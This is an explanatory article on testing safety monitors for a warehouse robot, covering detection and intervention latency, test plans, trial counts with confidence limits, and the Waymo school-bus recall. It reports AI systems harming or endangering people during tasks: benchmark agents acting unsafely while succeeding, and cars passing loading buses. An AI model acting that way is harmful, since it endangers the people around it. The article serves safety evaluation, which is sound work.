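Remote staff can make mistakes too, especially if they see only what the robot's cameras show. If the cameras don't cover the floor beside the wheels, they should send a worker.

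Restarting the robot doesn't change its policy, so if a guard blocks the pull on the crate and a remote worker presses "continue", the policy will probably output the same pull again. Someone first has to lift the heavier box down, and then the robot has to take a new image of the crate and repeat the check before moving its arm.

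## Testing the detector, the decision and the response together

Suppose a team tests the parts of the warehouse robot separately. The detector finds 95% of the objects placed in the aisle, the VLM judges 90% of the scenes correctly, and the brakes work every time. The whole chain would work in about 86% of cases if the errors were independent, but they seldom are, and each score comes from a different set of cases.

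Task success can't replace these scores. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), notes that a robot can keep behaving unsafely while completing its tasks. On EnvTrap's matched layouts, policies also caused harm despite identifying the right objects.

### Scoring success and safety on the same run

The *HAZARD Challenge* (2024) was an early benchmark for changing scenes. In its simulations, an agent tries to rescue valuable objects while fire, flood or wind changes the surroundings. Agents are scored on the value they save, how long they take and how badly the objects are damaged. Because the agent starts with a rescue task, the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot fetching a crate would notice a fire.

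*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks involving websites, phone apps, simulated household planning and a simulated robot arm. Even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. At worst, an agent completed the task but did something unsafe along the way 41% of the time. These figures cover software agents as well as robots, so they are not accident rates for robots.

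BeSafe-Bench reports how often success and safety occur together, which two separate averages can't show. If a robot succeeds in 60% of runs and is safe in 60%, it could be both successful and safe in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. GPT-5 wrote the risky versions of the tasks and helped judge the results, so a kind of harm it overlooks could be missing from both the tasks and the judgments. The scores record whether the agent was safe, but not how soon it responded to the risk.

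### Timing one change from start to finish

An end-to-end test follows a single change through the whole system. Someone makes the change at a known moment, and the team records when it becomes visible to the robot's sensors, when the alarm sounds, when the robot's movement changes and whether harm follows. Cameras fixed to the racks should record when the change is made, and a person can find when it became visible to the robot by reviewing the robot's recorded images. The robot's alarm log isn't enough, because it contains no entry for a change the robot missed.

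Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define two delays in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions. Detection latency runs from the start of the hazard to the first alarm that the system can act on. Intervention latency runs from that alarm until a stop, a fallback or a human takeover has taken effect. They also ask testers to report the deadline for preventing harm, because two detectors with similar scores can differ in whether they raise the alarm in time.

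Suppose a padded dummy slides out from behind a rack and stops 4 m ahead of the robot, which is travelling at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and must keep a margin of 0.3 m.

| Event | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy starts to move behind the rack | 0 s | 0 s |
| Dummy becomes visible | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Alarm sounds | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Brakes act | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Latest safe moment for the brakes to act | 2.1 s | 2.1 s |
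| Distance left when the robot stops | 1.5 m | 0.03 m |

In both runs, the detector found the dummy and the robot didn't touch it, so both would pass a test that counted only detections and collisions. The second run fails because the robot stopped 3 cm from the dummy and would have hit it if the floor had been slightly slippery.

When to start timing a detection depends on the kind of change. If the night shift moved a pallet six hours ago, timing should start when the pallet comes into view, because the delay since the move would be meaningless. For a person behind a rack, it is useful to time from both the person's arrival and the moment they become visible. The time before they become visible depends on the robot's route and speed, and the time from then until the alarm depends on the monitor.

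Wang and colleagues list further measures for the stages after detection. The table applies them to invented results from 60 dangerous and 60 harmless runs, and adds a separate row for late alarms.

| Measure | What the team counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Dangerous runs with no alarm | 3 of 60 |
| Late alarms | Dangerous runs with an alarm after the deadline | 2 of 60 |
| Fallback availability | Timely alarms for which a safe response was still possible | 54 of 55 |
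| Failed handoffs | Requests to a person or a backup controller that brought no answer, a late one or a wrong one | 3 of 20 |
| Needless interventions | Harmless runs in which the robot stopped or called for help | 6 of 60 |
| Lost task performance | Crates fetched per hour, without and with the monitor | 10.0 and 9.2 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 57 of the 60 dangerous runs, or 95%. If every failed handoff led to harm, the robot prevented harm in only 51, or 85%. A better detector could have prevented at most five of the nine failures.

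The last two rows are included because a robot that stops on every trip would avoid almost all harm but never complete a delivery. Wang and colleagues also suggest counting a recovery only if the system returns to a defined safe state and a permitted mode within a stated time. By that definition, a robot that stops for the dummy and stays there until the end of the shift hasn't recovered, even though it prevented a collision.

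Published tests seldom cover detection, decision and response together. Kim and colleagues describe safety evaluation in robot manipulation as fragmented, with separate measures for checking plans, completing tasks safely, detecting failures during a run and recovering from them. They also describe methods for intervening when a model is uncertain as immature. Operators will therefore usually have to run the combined test in their own buildings.

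### A test plan for the warehouse robot

The test plan needs a dangerous version of each kind of change and a harmless control that looks about as unusual. It also needs changes the engineers never used when tuning the robot.

| Kind of change | Dangerous version | Harmless control | Withheld from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hazard | Dummy crosses the robot's path | Dummy moves at the same speed behind a barrier | Empty cart rolls out with nobody pushing it |
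| Semi-static change | Pallet stands half a metre into the aisle | Pallet moves the same distance inside an empty bay | Rack beam sticks out at the height of the arm |
| Novel object | Plastic wrap lies on the route | Wrap lies flat beside the route | Loose cable lies across the route |
| Changed relation | Heavier box rests on the crate | Same box stands on the floor beside the crate | Strap ties the crate to its neighbour |

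The robot should also drive past the stack with the box still on the crate, as a further harmless control.

Someone who doesn't tune the robot should choose the withheld changes and keep them secret until the software is final. The changes should be of a kind the team hasn't prepared for, so if it has prepared for plastic wrap, a new brand of wrap isn't enough. If the robot drives over a withheld cable and the engineers adjust the detector in response, the cable becomes part of the tuning data, and the next test needs a different object.

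A test could run as follows:

1. The team freezes the software and the alarm thresholds, having set the thresholds on separate normal runs.
2. It writes down what counts as a pass, such as stopping at least 0.3 m from the dummy.
3. It mixes dangerous runs, harmless controls and ordinary trips in random order, and varies the lighting and the direction of approach.
4. Remote staff answer the robot's requests without knowing which runs are dangerous.
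5. An observer with a separate stop button ends any run that could hurt someone, and the team counts it as a failure.
6. The team publishes every run, including those that ended early.

Some runs should include a second fault. Wang and colleagues recommend testing with delayed alarms, disabled monitors and unavailable backup controllers. In the warehouse, the team could put a pallet in the bay the robot would retreat to, cut its radio link or leave its request for help unanswered for five minutes. These runs show whether the robot has a safe default when its first response fails.

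### How many trials are enough

The plan includes 60 dangerous and 60 harmless runs for each of the four kinds of change, or 480 runs in total. At ten minutes each, they take 80 hours. That is a lot of work for a small team, and the conclusions are still limited.

Suppose the robot prevents harm in all 60 dangerous runs of one kind. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest failure rate compatible with it at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 0.05:

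p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A robot that fails nearly 5% of the time could therefore still pass all 60 runs. One that fails 2% of the time has about a 30% chance of doing so. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 500 hours of testing. The table shows how many more runs it needs if some fail.

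| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If it adds runs after each failure until the figures look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Repeated runs in the same layout provide less evidence than the same number of runs in different layouts. If the team tests six layouts ten times each, and the robot always does the same thing in the same layout, the team has six independent results, not 60. Six successes rule out only failure rates above about 39%. Each run is more informative if the team moves the box, changes the lamps and has the robot approach from another side.

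Combining the results for the four kinds of change can also mislead. If 240 dangerous runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.2%, but only for an equal mix of the four. The limit for plastic wrap alone is 4.9%, because only 60 of the runs included it.

These rates are per dangerous encounter, but an operator usually wants the rate per trip. If plastic wrap lies on the route on one trip in 100, a 4.9% failure rate means about one failure in 2,000 trips. At ten trips an hour, that is about one every 200 hours. A heavier box on the crate might occur ten times less often but do much more damage, so the operator needs a separate estimate for it.

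Results from the harmless control runs also need confidence intervals. Six needless interventions in 60 harmless runs give an estimated rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 20%.

### What simulation, staged trials and fleet records can each show

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures across thousands of layouts, including ones too dangerous to stage, and what a different action would have done | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave the same way |
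| Staged physical trials | Actual delays and stopping distances, with a known start for each change | Rare failures, and changes nobody thought to stage |
| Fleet records | How often changes occur in normal work, including surprising ones | Missed events, and what would have happened otherwise |

A simulator can run 2,995 trials overnight, but the confidence limit applies only to the simulated robot. Wang and colleagues warn that simulations may leave out sensor artefacts, contact forces, motor and network delays, and the way people adapt to a robot. EnvTrap's guard, for example, let through more harm on physical robots than in simulation. To check for this kind of gap, the team can repeat 50 simulated layouts with the real robot and compare alarm times and final distances. If the real brakes act 0.3 seconds later than the simulated ones, the team can correct the simulator before relying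 on its other results.

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A proof about the braking controller gives a formal guarantee, provided the distance readings are correct. Sixty varied runs can give statistical evidence about similar layouts. A single demonstration of the robot stopping is empirical evidence that it can stop, but gives almost no information about how often it will fail.

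Fleet records cover far more driving than any staged test, but to calculate a useful failure rate, the team needs to know how often the cars met the situation in question. In December 2025, NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 citations to its school-bus fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so the per-mile rate understates how often the cars failed when they met one. If a car met a loading bus once every 10,000 miles, an invented figure, the rate would be about one citation per 120 buses.

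### Checking a fix in the field

The recall that followed, number 25E084, covered 3,067 vehicles. According to the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo's cars had long had features meant to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software treated them as being in its way. A test of the new prediction method alone might have missed the fault, because it arose when the method interacted with an older feature.

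Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. The regulator, NHTSA, opened its first investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed new software on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions from the fault.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the city's school district dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and in one of them a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations,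 which brought the total to 24 by January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

One of the later cases had a different cause from the recalled fault. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In an end-to-end test, this would count as a failed handoff. The car was right to stop, and it would have avoided the violation if its software had kept it waiting for the bus.

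Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so counting violations alone can't show whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers. Based on the data he could find, Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's cars do much worse. A firm comparison would need the number of loading buses each group encountered.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to its record, most of the incidents reported during the first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The Straits Times reported that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

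Most of the violations came after the fix, so it didn't end them, but it may still have made them less frequent. The period after the fix was several times as long as the one before it, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved the weekly rate. Publicity may also have led people to report more of them.

Austin's figures are also inconclusive. The district counted five more violations in the roughly eight weeks after its letter. If schools were closed for two or three of those weeks, the earlier rate would have produced about eight violations. Even if that rate hadn't changed, a count of five or fewer would occur by chance almost one time in five.

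Waymo's months without a citation are potentially stronger evidence. At Austin's earlier rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of even two school weeks without a violation. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues one, and Waymo's statement doesn't include the number of loading buses its cars met. NHTSA would need that number, and the cause of each remaining incident, to tell whether the repair worked or whether the cars met fewer buses or fewer violations were reported.

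A warehouse operator can collect this information from the start. Suppose an update makes the robot check for anything resting on a crate before pulling it. The operator can install the update on half the robots and run both groups in the same aisles during the same weeks, with a worker checking every pull by the robots without the update. The operator should log every loaded crate, because it takes 299 without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%. The updated robots should also repeat the tests for people, pallets and plastic wrap, since changing the crate check may delay another alarm. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on fixed test cases and newly discovered hazards, and testing that the team can restore the old version. If the updated robots stop pulling loaded crates but brake later for people, the operator should restore the old software and have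 a worker inspect each crate until the engineers fix the delay.
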